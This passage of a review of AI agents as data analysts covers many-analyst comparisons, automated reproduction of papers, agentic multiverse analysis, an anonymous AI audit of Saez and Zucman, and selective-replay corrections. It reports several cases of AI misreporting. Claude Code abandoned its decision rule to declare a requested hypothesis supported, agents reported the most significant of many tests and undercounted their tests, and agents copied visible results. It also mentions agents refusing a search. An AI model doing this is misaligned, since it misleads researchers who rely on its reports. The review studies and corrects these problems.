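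Several differences between the experiments, including the language models used, could explain the conflict. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared an anti-immigration belief with no stated belief. Most of the specifications that Miao's agents tried gave negative estimates, so adding an anti-immigration belief may change little. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged every specification that an agent ran, which hides any bias in which one the agent chose to report. Their agents did not have to work through ten rounds while seeing earlier results, and the gap in Miao's experiment developed over those rounds. Bertran and colleagues also found only modest effects of belief, so the 72% should not be taken as typical of AI analysts.

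An explicit request had a much larger effect on one of the agents. Alizadeh and colleagues asked both agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates changed little, with the share of significantly negative ones rising from 19% to 26%. Yet it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Codex did so in 5 runs, up from 3.

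Claude Code mostly reached a verdict of support by leaving out the rule for deriving a verdict from the estimates. Under the ordinary prompt, many of its plans set a standard in advance, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. Under the new prompt, 12 of the 20 plans contained no such standard, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support. A specification curve would not have revealed the problem, because it plots the estimates and not the agent's conclusion about them. Organisers can prevent this by setting the rule themselves and having a program apply it.

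### Agents and people on the same data

Alizadeh and colleagues also compared the agents' ordinary runs with 20 of the human immigration teams. For every specification, they recorded which of 174 possible choices it included. They measured the similarity of two specifications by dividing the number of choices found in both by the number found in at least one. The table gives the median similarity for pairs of specifications, where 1 means identical.

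| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Claude Code | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Codex | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Codex's runs varied the least. Claude Code's varied as much as the human teams' analyses did, but in different ways, and the two agents resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. Claude Code's main analysis put the immigrant share and the yearly change into the same regression, which none of the 342 human specifications did. Its plans also often included a test that dropped one country at a time, which no human plan named. Human teams were more likely to include Eastern European countries, and a quarter of them used models with separate levels for countries and years, compared with only one Claude Code run and no Codex runs.

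Most estimates from all three groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but 19% of the human results were significantly positive, compared with 16% for Codex and 4% for Claude Code. Claude Code ran 1,058 specifications, about three times as many as Codex. Like the human teams, the agents could search the web, so some of their agreement with people may come from reading about a well-known study.

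Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, made a closer comparison in finance. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same instructions as the 164 human teams and ran it 158 times. The table shows some of the choices that the teams and the model made for the question about market efficiency.

| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average the percentage changes between periods | 58% | 0% |
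| Average the changes in logarithms | 6% | 0% |
| Fit a straight-line trend | 36% | 100% |
| Remove or limit extreme values | 34% | 0% |
| Leave out the start and end of the trading day | 24% | 0% |
| Work with daily data | 32% | 1% |

The model's estimates were less scattered than the human ones for most questions. For clients' trading revenue, the model's interquartile range was 4.5 points, compared with 21.4 for people. Market orders were an exception, with a range of 4.1 points for the model and 0.8 for people. On the more complicated questions, the model's estimates also centred on different values from the human ones.

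Because Huang and colleagues could not show the confidential trades to an outside model, GPT-5.2 wrote its code from a description of the data, and the researchers ran it on their own computers. An analyst who cannot see the data has less reason to remove extreme values. In Gao and Xiao's study, where the agents could inspect the data, about 15% did limit or remove them.

Even after seeing the data, none of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents used percentage changes, the most common human method. Gao and Xiao suggest that their wording may have favoured a straight-line trend because it asked for an average change per year. That can't be the whole explanation, since Huang and colleagues used the human teams' instructions and got the same result.

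The narrower habit was probably an improvement here, because averaging percentage changes gave absurd trends with daily data in the human experiment. Huang and colleagues call any departure from the human distribution an "AI error", but they say that researchers would welcome this one. But a model might avoid a good method just as uniformly, and comparing its copies would not reveal the problem.

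### A hundred copies or several models

Running many copies of one model shows how much its answer depends on chance. It can also reveal analysis choices that the model makes only occasionally. If each run has a probability $p$ of making a certain choice, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs makes it is $1-(1-p)^n$. One of the 35 Codex agents measured volume in dollars, which suggests a probability of about 3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing this choice at least once is about 25% with ten runs and about 94% with a hundred.

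But running more copies of an agent will never produce an analysis that the agent has zero probability of choosing. None of Gao and Xiao's agents averaged percentage changes in 150 runs, so the chance that any given agent would do so is probably below 2%, compared with 58% for a human team. And fifty Opus agents that all choose the variance ratio provide little more evidence than one, as with human analysts who all follow the same textbook.

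Several models can dilute the habits of each one. Suppose the typical estimates of different models scatter around their common average with standard deviation $\sigma_m$, and runs of the same model scatter around its typical estimate with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. With $M$ models and $n$ runs of each, the average of all the runs will usually miss the common average by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_m^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{Mn}}$$

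If both standard deviations are 0.6 points in the tutoring example, a hundred runs of one model leave an error of about 0.60 points. Running each of five models twenty times costs about the same and reduces the error to 0.27 points. Cui and Alexander therefore advise researchers to run an analysis several times and to use models from at least two companies.

The formula assumes that all the runs estimate the same quantity and that the models' habits are unrelated. Averaging a rise in dollar volume with a fall in share volume gives a number that describes neither. Models can also share habits. Huang and colleagues found that three other OpenAI models took much the same paths as GPT-5.2, and in the immigration study the two companies' agents were closer to each other than to people.

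Disagreement between models can mislead too. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared how seven language models scored companies' earnings calls on 13 measures. If a call were ambiguous, investors and financial analysts should also disagree about it. But the calls on which the models disagreed most did not lead to more varied forecasts, heavier trading or larger price swings. The models may have disagreed because each reads text differently, rather than because the calls were unclear.

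Researchers therefore need to trace a disagreement to a particular analytic choice before they treat it as uncertainty about the world. They also need to look for options that no model tries. Neither Claude nor GPT-5.2 used the finance teams' favourite method, so an organiser who wanted to include it would have to ask an agent specifically for that method or recruit a person who would use it.

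## AI agents that reanalyse published papers

The agents in those experiments started with a question and a data file. A published paper also provides an answer, a description of the method and, in many journals, the code. An agent can therefore try to reproduce the paper's numbers, then look for the choices they depend on.

### A trial with ChatGPT in 2024

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether AI helps people check papers. Between February and November 2024 they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Human-only teams could not use AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked, and AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT. The organisers trusted the AI-led teams not to look at the paper, data or code themselves.

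Each team had seven hours to work on one published study. It ran the authors' code to reproduce a few selected results, searched for errors and proposed up to two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds up. The organisers had already reproduced the selected results. At each event, they also knew of coding errors in two of the studies and had not made them public. They counted an error as major if it could affect the paper's estimates.

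| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them (minutes) | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

The AI-assisted teams, which used ChatGPT, did about as well as the human-only teams on most tasks but found fewer than half as many major errors. The unadjusted difference in averages has a p-value of 0.049, which falls to 0.006 after adjusting for factors such as the event and the members' seniority. The trial cannot show why the AI-assisted teams missed more. Across all groups, the average team missed about 85% of the known errors.

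The AI-led result reflects the tools of 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues call 37% a likely lower bound. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window that could run Python, while the studies' code was in Stata or R. When the chatbot could not run an analysis, a person had to run its code elsewhere and give it the error message, without looking at the files that caused the problem. An agent now does all of this itself. Models have also become much better at spotting errors. The best score on the benchmark in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) rose from about 30% to 99% in roughly eighteen months.

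### Rerunning the authors' code

Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, used Claude to direct the reproduction of 384 papers from three leading political science journals. The language model selects each step and interprets error messages, but it does no statistics. Ordinary programs download the authors' files, run their code and record every regression. Another program rounds each coefficient to the number of decimal places in the paper and checks for an exact match with the published value. The median paper with usable files took less than ten minutes.

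Of the 384 papers, 109 had no files posted and 24 relied on data that the authors could not share. The system fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251 (94%), matching every coefficient in the main regression tables, though it had to repair the code for ten of these. Most failures therefore occurred before any code ran. In one typical paper, about vote buying in Colombia, the system matched 31 of the 35 coefficients in under four minutes. The other four needed survey data that the public files did not include.

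Xu and Yang developed the system by adding a rule whenever a new kind of failure recurred, so its success on these papers could overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar ones. But it also handled all 25 papers they added to a separate set of tests. The estimated share of all papers that the system could fully reproduce rose from 30% before the journals adopted data-sharing rules to 80% afterwards.

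Economics looks much worse in Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*. Their workflow examined 4,452 sets of files from five journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78%. This is compatible with Xu and Yang's result, because Xu and Yang checked only coefficients in the main regression tables, and a discrepancy in an appendix may have no effect on a paper's claim. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

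### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

An agent that reruns a paper's code will repeat any mistake in it, and does not test whether the paper describes the analysis correctly. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave agents the data and a description of the methods, but not the code or the results. It used 48 economics and political science papers that human checkers had already reproduced.

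A language model reads the paper and writes out its methods without any numerical results. It also copies the layout of each table and blanks out the numbers. A separate agent then writes new code to fill in the tables, and a program compares them with the originals cell by cell. Hiding the results is essential because agents in early trials often copied results they could see. Kohler and colleagues also searched the logs for forbidden files and for numbers that an agent had typed in rather than calculated.

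The share of coefficients with the same sign as the original ranged from 75% to 91%, depending on the agent. Guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. The best agent used GPT-5.4 with OpenCode, software that lets a model read files and run programs. The same model scored 75% with different software, so this kind of test measures the whole system, not just the language model. The agents' scores exclude cells they left blank. The best agent filled in 86% of the coefficients, so it got the sign right for about 78% of all those it should have produced.

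More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones. This is a lenient test of whether an agent has rebuilt the same analysis. For the tutoring study's top row, any estimate from 0.06 to 5.94 points would pass, and all eight rows would pass. An agent can also do well on this test while its estimates vary a lot between runs. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the task with two of the agents, 25% to 32% of the paired coefficients from the same agent differed by more than 1.96 standard errors.

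The most common cause of a mismatch was a paper that described its methods incompletely or contradicted its own code. In one case, the data identified political parties by number and the paper did not explain the numbering. One agent assumed that party 100 was the Democrats, and another correctly chose 200. A language model made these diagnoses, and human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 causes they examined, so the exact share of mismatches due to each cause is uncertain. The example still shows that a failed match is ambiguous, because the paper's conclusion might be sound even though a reader could not repeat the analysis from the text.

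### How agentic multiverse analysis works

Gao and Xiao built a system called agentic multiverse analysis to test whether other reasonable choices in the analysis would have changed a published result. Matching the published number does not show this. The system divides the work among several agents so that none checks its own output, partly because the agents in their earlier 150-agent pilot had copied each other's reports.

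One agent drafts a short file that names the paper's main claim and the number to reproduce, and a person reviews it. For the tutoring paper, the number would be the 3.0 points in the top row. A reproduction agent then runs the paper's original code or rewrites it in another language. No later step starts until this agent has obtained the original result.

A brainstorming agent lists the forks. It reads the paper's design, the raw data and the code, and must tie every option to an actual variable or file. It proposed 138 to 266 options per paper. A validation agent then rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, according to whether it makes theoretical sense, is statistically sound and adds something new. In the tutoring study, this agent should rule out the adjustment for pupils' confidence.

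The validation agent also chooses the significance test. It makes these choices before any agent has run the alternatives, so their results cannot influence it. But the analysis is not fully blind, because the published estimate already exists. Across ten papers, the validation agents rated 952 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. Combining all the valid options would produce a very large number of specifications, so the agent selects the four to eight decisions it considers most important and fixes the rest at a default. It also adds a few questionable options and flags them.

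An implementation agent writes a script that runs the whole grid. A review agent checks the script against the list of forks and the raw data, and returns the script if it finds a serious fault. Across the ten papers, the review agents found five faults that would have made the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. One script included a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, but the true effect had contaminated the test's data. The script would still have produced a plausible number, and the review agent caught the problem before any person did.

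Finally, a commentary agent looks up what the authors wrote about the most influential forks, and a report agent assembles the results, taking every number directly from the scripts. The process cost $28 to $96 per paper (median $56) and took the agents a median of 3.2 hours.

### Sign consistency, survival and invalidation

Gao and Xiao summarise each grid with three rates. Suppose it contains $N$ valid specifications, and specification $i$ gives the estimate $b_i$ with p-value $p_i$. Let $s$ be the sign of the published effect. Then

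$$\text{sign consistency}=\frac{\#\{i:\operatorname{sign}(b_i)=s\}}{N}$$

$$\text{survival}=\frac{\#\{i:\operatorname{sign}(b_i)=s \text{ and } p_i<0.05\}}{N}$$

A fork's invalidation rate is the highest survival rate among its options minus the lowest. A large value means that the choice made at that fork largely decides whether the claim holds.

All eight estimates in the tutoring table are positive, so sign consistency is 100%, and one is significant, so survival is 12.5%. One of the four estimates that exclude absent pupils is significant, compared with none of the four that use filled-in scores for them, so this fork has an invalidation rate of 25 percentage points. The other two forks have the same rate because only one combination of the three choices gives a significant result.

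The paper that Gao and Xiao call Paper A estimates the effect of a policy by comparing outcomes just before and just after the date it began. All 216 specifications gave a positive effect, for a sign consistency of 100%. Removing duplicates left 191 distinct estimates. Of these, 58 were also significant, so survival was 30%.

The most influential fork was the definition of the outcome. With the published definition, 58% of the specifications survived (coincidentally the same number as before), but with the alternative only 2% did, so the invalidation rate was 56 points. The validation agent also rejected the published control variables because some were measured after the policy began, and without them the median estimate was about half the published one. The full set of results gives good reason to believe in the direction of the effect but not in its published size, whereas the 30% alone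 might suggest that the claim was probably false.

### Results for ten papers

Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a management journal and ran 1,755 specifications in all. Papers D and F each have two rows because the agents assessed two results from each separately.

| Paper | Specifications | Sign consistency | Survival | An important issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Definition of the outcome |
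| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | Standard errors that ignore how treatment was assigned |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | The same problem with standard errors |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | Few treated units, which makes any significance test uncertain |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | A sample that depends on choices people made after treatment |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Comparisons with groups that already had the treatment |
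| F, main result | 96 | 100% | 67% | Mathematical form of the treatment variable |
| F, second result | 74 | 68% | 20% | The same choice of form |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | Rule for cleaning the sample |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Choice of significance test |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | An earlier difference in trends |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | An apparent effect before treatment began |

Reanalysis usually confirmed the direction of the published effect, but the effect often lost its statistical significance. Paper C had calculated its standard errors as though treatment varied at a finer level than it did. Suppose the school district had given tutors to five whole schools and none to five others. A good head teacher would raise the scores of everyone in a school, so 400 pupils would provide less information than if each had entered the draw separately. Correcting Paper C's standard errors raised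 the p-value of its own analysis from below 0.001 to 0.150, although the median estimate across the specifications was still about 1.2 times the published one.

The agents found that Paper E's estimated effect came entirely from comparing groups that had just started treatment with groups already receiving it. These comparisons can mislead when the effect grows over time. For example, if schools introduce tutoring in different years and pupils in the early schools are still improving, the late starters may appear to fall behind just as their tutoring begins. When the agents removed these comparisons, 78% of the specifications gave an effect in the opposite direction, although only one of those was significant.

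High survival can also be misleading. In Paper J, 91 specifications survived, but 90 of them also showed an "effect" before the treatment started, so something other than the treatment must have contributed to the difference.

In five of the ten papers, the agents found an explicit claim that the paper's own data did not support. One paper said that calculating standard errors at the level of assignment made no difference, but every main result lost significance when the agents calculated them that way. When authors had explained and defended an important choice, the assessment often supported it.

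### How far to trust the verdicts

These ten papers cannot show how fragile published research is in general. They all come from one journal. Gao and Xiao chose three while building the system and two for their subject matter, and drew the other five at random from a single year. They keep the papers' identities and the detailed reports confidential to protect the original authors' reputations. Other researchers can run the public software on different papers, but they cannot check whether the agents interpreted Paper E correctly.

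The fixed cut-off of 0.05 makes some results look more fragile than they are. Paper G's published analysis had a p-value of 0.033 under the chosen test. The agents found a problem with the sample and tried several ways to correct it, which gave p-values from 0.051 to 0.098. All of these count as failures, just as a p-value of 0.9 would. A study with few participants can also have a low survival rate simply because its estimate is imprecise.

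Experts may also dispute the validation agent's rulings, which depend partly on the language model used. Gao and Xiao repeated all ten assessments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the overall verdict was the same for only six. For Paper H, the original validation agent chose a test based on redrawing the study's random assignment, and nothing survived. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a different test, and 38% survived. Both tests have a respectable statistical basis. For Paper I, GPT-5.6 Sol did not allow for the earlier difference in trends, so survival was 46% instead of 10%.

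The system's own analysis also involved choices that affected the result. To test Paper A's whole set of estimates at once, the agents pretended that the policy had begun on other dates and counted how often the results were as strong. The p-value was 0.09 with the original false dates and 0.035 after they were moved further from the real date at the review stage. The change was reasonable because the earlier comparisons overlapped with the real policy, but a sceptic could say that many choices in the papers under review were reasonable too. A third model rejected this kind of test for Paper A altogether.

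Gao and Xiao acknowledge that they don't know how often their system raises false alarms. Measuring that would require papers with known strengths and weaknesses. They treat an assessment as evidence that people can challenge, and recommend letting authors inspect it and respond before anyone names their paper.

### The audit of Saez and Zucman

In October 2026, an anonymous author published an AI audit of research by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists at the University of California, Berkeley, who study inequality and taxation. Their papers include estimates of how much money wealth taxes would raise. The audit's website, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, covers 138 papers, many written with other economists.

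According to the website, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper separately. They recalculated the main numbers from the authors' files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics. A third agent then tried to refute each reported problem, discarded those it refuted and looked for any that both auditors had missed. The anonymous author says the final list had 2,035 problems, including 147 serious enough to change a headline number, and that 69% of the papers had at least one of these.

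One allegation concerns a paper by Tippet and Zucman on a minimum tax for the richest people in Britain. A household would pay the difference between 2% of its wealth and the income tax it already pays. The anonymous author alleges that the paper assumes this income tax is 0.2% of wealth, while the study it cites assumes 1.2% for people worth between £100 million and £1 billion. On a fortune of £500 million, the new tax would be £9 million under the first assumption and £4 million under the second. The anonymous author claims that using the 1.2% figure would reduce the estimated total revenue from about £10 billion to £8 billion. An outsider could test part of this allegation by reading the cited study.

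Other entries are closer to judgment calls than errors. Saez and Zucman assume that shareholders bear all corporate tax, whereas government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear some of it. The website lists this as a moderate problem. Its anonymous author estimates that the tax rate of the top 1% has fallen by 13 percentage points since 1950 under Saez and Zucman's assumption and by 8 to 10 points under the agencies' assumption.

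The economist Tyler Cowen brought the audit to wide attention on 28 October, shortly before the American midterm elections. In a blog post of the same title, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, Cowen (2026) called the audit "both extensive and thorough", thanked an anonymous reader for it, and wrote, "We need a radical revaluation of this work." Elon Musk then amplified the post on X.

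Zucman replied the next day that researchers around the world had long scrutinised the work (Kelkar, 2026, *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*). "Our code and data are public," he wrote, adding that other economists had discussed comments, extensions and refinements at conferences and in journals for many years. "This is how science operates," he wrote. He also called the promotion of the audit a hit job, pointed to Cowen's connection with the investor Peter Thiel, and described Cowen as a "merchant of doubt", a comparison with people who denied the dangers of smoking and global warming.

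Zucman has a strong point about openness. Anyone can examine the files behind his research, and the audit relied on them. Kelkar, a Berkeley colleague of both economists, notes that the anonymous author released neither data nor code for the audit. A critic who signs a journal comment has to defend the analysis, whereas nobody can question this author or see exactly what the agents did. But Zucman's answer does not settle the individual allegations. Years of scrutiny make a serious error less likely, though ERROR found one in a well-known paper that had passed peer review. Cowen's connections don't affect whether a calculation is correct.

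According to the website, 97% of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction made the paper's claim look too strong (703, against 19 that made it look too weak). Random mistakes should split more evenly, so the imbalance might reflect bias in the research, but it might equally come from the audit. The third agent graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's main claim, and a mistake that made the claim look too weak would hardly undermine it. Without the code, readers cannot tell whether the auditors were also instructed to look for one kind of mistake.

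The audit also has no comparison group. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026), a later post, cites an exercise in which *The Economist* and the research-checking firm Refine examined 100 random papers accepted by the top five economics journals. Their AI models, with a human reviewer looking for serious errors, flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper. The anonymous audit reported 2,035, or about 15 per paper, so its total is not evidence of unusually careless work. Refine found a grave error in one paper in ten, compared with 69% in the audit, but the two exercises used different methods and may have defined serious errors differently.

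The audit's website describes only one check, which was done by the audit's own third agent. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., whose response Kelkar discusses, expects AI to make independent checking much cheaper, and used Claude to replicate and extend his own 1999 paper. But he argues that replicators must let others replicate their work, and that the failure of the audit's author to do so "is enough to ignore the exercise." Kelkar is less hopeful. He thinks AI could help researchers who cooperate, but expects its use against opponents to produce endless papers and rebuttals. He says that nothing came of this dispute.

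## Correcting a result for the search that produced it

A published p-value can be too small because the analyst chose the specification after looking at the results, and survival rates do not correct this error. Researchers can reset and rerun an AI analyst as often as they like, so they can measure how its choices depend on what it sees.

### Fixed and chosen analyses

Write $q$ for one analysis and $p_q$ for its p-value. If tutoring has no effect and the researcher settles on $q$ before seeing the data, then

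$$\Pr(p_q \le 0.05) = 0.05$$

A reader sees only the analysis that the researcher reported, so the relevant probability is

$$\Pr(p_q \le 0.05 \mid q \text{ chosen})$$

which can be much higher. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give an example with an agent that has two analyses to choose from. It reports the first with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise reports the second. When there is no effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the agent reports the first analysis on half of all datasets. On 4.875% of datasets, it reports the first analysis with a p-value of 0.05 or less. Dividing 4.875% by 50% gives a false-positive rate of 9.75%, the same as for the researcher who tested whichever of girls or boys showed the wider gap. The agent has calculated every number correctly.

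### Four agents and data with no effect

Gunsilius and colleagues measured how far real agents depart from 5%. They simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme, each with 2,000 participants, and randomly assigned half the participants in each trial to the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any of these outcomes.

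The prompt asked for "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study" and invited the agent to compare outcomes and groups of participants. The prompt also told the agent to discuss the alternatives it had considered, so it did not encourage hiding the search. The last three columns of the table cover only the reports whose main finding was significant.

| Agent | Main finding significant | Median number of tests the agent counted | Corrected for the number of tests | Gave the corrected p-value at the start of the report |
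|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% |

The analyses that Luna chose were individually sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the same code on fresh datasets with no effect, about 5% of the results were significant, as expected by chance. The problem came from choosing among many analyses. About 76 independent tests would give at least one significant result 98% of the time, so Luna's rate is roughly what one would expect from an agent that runs 90 tests and reports the best. Luna also reported a significant finding for 97% of 102 datasets that combined real data from three studies with a fake treatment, so the simulated data did not cause the problem.

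Most of the agents did try to correct their results for the search. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. It is reliable only if the researcher fixes the list of tests beforehand and includes every analysis that might have ended up in the report. The agents instead counted the tests they ran. Sol, studying a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage, counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer statistically significant. On random subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Across all these runs, Sol reported 129 different analyses, so a list of 26 was too short for the correction to be valid.

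An agent's willingness to search also depends on the wording of the request. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused to look for significant results. The same agents searched systematically through specifications when the prompt presented the search as a way to report uncertainty.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues hold the data fixed and vary the analysis. Their m-value measures how unusual a reported estimate is among the estimates that other plausible analyses would give. If $t_0$ is the reported estimate and $T$ is the estimate from a randomly drawn plausible analysis, then

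$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$$

Suppose AI agents analyse the tutoring data and log 100 estimates, three of which are 3.0 points or higher. The smaller tail for the published 3.0 is therefore 3%, and $m$ is 0.06. If the published estimate were 2.1 and 48 of the logged estimates were at or above it, $m$ would be 0.96, because 2.1 would be near the middle of the logged estimates.

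A hundred estimates are too few to determine $m$ precisely. If they are independent, the standard error of $m$ is 2√(0.03 × 0.97/100), or about 0.03, so the data cannot distinguish an $m$ of 0.06 from one of 0.03. Estimates from the same agent run tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Miao and colleagues call their procedure for collecting the estimates the Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they added 20 agents with no stated belief to the 40 with opposing ones. The agents logged about 6,000 specifications, and 4,392 remained after an AI reviewer removed those with serious errors. The whole set cost about $100. To compare results from different models, Miao and colleagues divided each estimate by its standard error. The middle 95% of these ratios ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive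 one.

They then placed 897 specifications from 42 human teams in this distribution. If the human results were random draws from it, 5% would have an $m$ below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

The excess could also come from the choice of model. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that no agent had tried, and an unusual model can put a result in the tail even if the team ran nothing else. A small $m$ doesn't prove a mistake either. If 97 agents overlooked that the school district had assigned tutors to whole schools, the three that allowed for it might be the only ones in the tail.

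The m-value therefore depends on who proposes the analyses. Suppose someone adds 50 estimates from agents that strongly believe in tutoring, and 12 of them are 3.0 or higher. Now 15 of 150 estimates are in the upper tail, and the m-value of the published result rises from 0.06 to 0.20, although neither the data nor the published analysis has changed. If every agent had adjusted for last year's scores, no estimate would have reached 3.0 and the m-value would have been zero.

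Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend publishing the prompts and models with every m-value. When they rebuilt the distribution with Codex, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of 0.05. But giving agents opposing beliefs may no longer spread out their results as it did before. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment and again found a wide gap with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief.

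### Selective replay

Gunsilius and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and vary the data. Their method, selective replay, follows from Bayes' rule. If $u$ is the reported p-value and there is no real effect, then

$$\Pr(p_q \le u \mid q \text{ chosen}) = \Pr(p_q \le u)\,\frac{\Pr(q \text{ chosen} \mid p_q \le u)}{\Pr(q \text{ chosen})} = u\,\lambda$$

The last step holds because a valid p-value falls at or below $u$ with probability $u$. The ratio $\lambda$ is how often the agent chooses $q$ when $q$ gives a result at least as favourable as the reported one, divided by how often it chooses $q$ overall. The corrected p-value is $u\lambda$.

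Suppose an agent compares the plain averages in the tutoring data and reports a p-value of 0.03. In reruns, it chooses this comparison on 40% of datasets where the comparison gives 0.03 or less, but on only 20% of all datasets. The ratio of these rates is 2, so the corrected p-value is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. If the agent chose the comparison equally often whatever the result, the ratio would be 1 and the original p-value would need no correction.

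Researchers usually have only one dataset, so they draw random subsamples from it. They first run the agent's finished code on each subsample, which takes very little time, and group the subsamples by whether the p-value is at least as small as the original. Then they reset the agent and rerun it with the original prompt on subsamples from both groups. After each run, the agent describes its analysis and judges whether it matches the original one.

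The subsamples have to look like ordinary data. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the file and spent part of their analysis trying to explain the difference. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore updated the documentation for every subsample.

They applied the method to the immigration data with a prompt from an imaginary researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted "the most compelling finding" for a policy meeting. Luna tested six kinds of welfare support and led with support for the unemployed, which was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.0123). It had described its further regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model".

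In the reruns, Luna chose the same analysis on 79 of the 500 subsamples where the result was at least as significant as the original, and on 32 of the other 500. With no real effect, the first group would make up only 1.23% of datasets, so the overall rate is 0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4%, or about 6.5%. The first group's rate is 2.42 times the overall rate, which raises the p-value from 0.0123 to 0.0299, still significant.

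The m-value of the same result was 0.23, based on 811 analyses from 60 agents. The estimate was therefore typical of the alternatives, even though the agent had been more likely to choose it because it was significant.

Gunsilius and colleagues also tested the method on cases where they knew the right answer. They told an agent to report a particular specification if it was negative and significant, and otherwise to report the most negative alternative. The correction raised the p-value from 0.026 to 0.366, close to the exact value of 0.350. When they told the agent to report the same specification regardless of the results, the ratio was exactly 1. For Luna's reports on the imaginary employment programme, the correction cut the false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%.

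The ratio is specific to one agent, one prompt and one dataset. In the minimum-wage study, it was 1.72 for Luna and 1.00 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which in 97% of its runs declined to lead with the most significant result. But the same model reported significant findings in 74% of the trials where there was no effect.

### What replay assumes and costs

Selective replay corrects only for the choice of analysis. The original p-value must be valid for a fixed analysis, so the method would not correct standard errors that ignore how a study assigned its treatment. The agent must also describe its work accurately, and its code must do what the agent says it does.

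The units in the data, such as pupils or countries, must be independent of one another, which rules out most time series. The agent must also respond to results in a subsample much as it does to results in the full data. The mathematical guarantee applies when the subsamples are a very small share of the data. The simulations used 10%, but the immigration study used 16 of 46 countries and the minimum-wage study 150 of 410 restaurants, both more than a third. The corrections for these two studies are therefore less certain than the simulations suggest.

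The agent also has to choose the same analysis as the original report often enough for researchers to estimate the ratio. For 19 of 99 reports on the employment programme, none of the 640 reruns matched the original, so the method gave no estimate. A narrower question would make matches more likely.

Reruns can be expensive. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for their agents, computing a single p-value from 640 reruns would cost about $1,075. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. When Gunsilius and colleagues set the programme's effect at a 6.2-percentage-point rise in employment, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test found a significant result 49% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

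The method does not work on a human analyst's choices, because the analyst cannot forget the original data and analyse hundreds of subsamples as if each were the first. Other people could analyse the subsamples, but their choices would reflect their own habits rather than the analyst's. The same problem arises if a person reads an agent's results and then rewrites the prompt. That decision becomes part of the search, and rerunning the agent cannot reproduce it.

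### Fixing the analysis in advance

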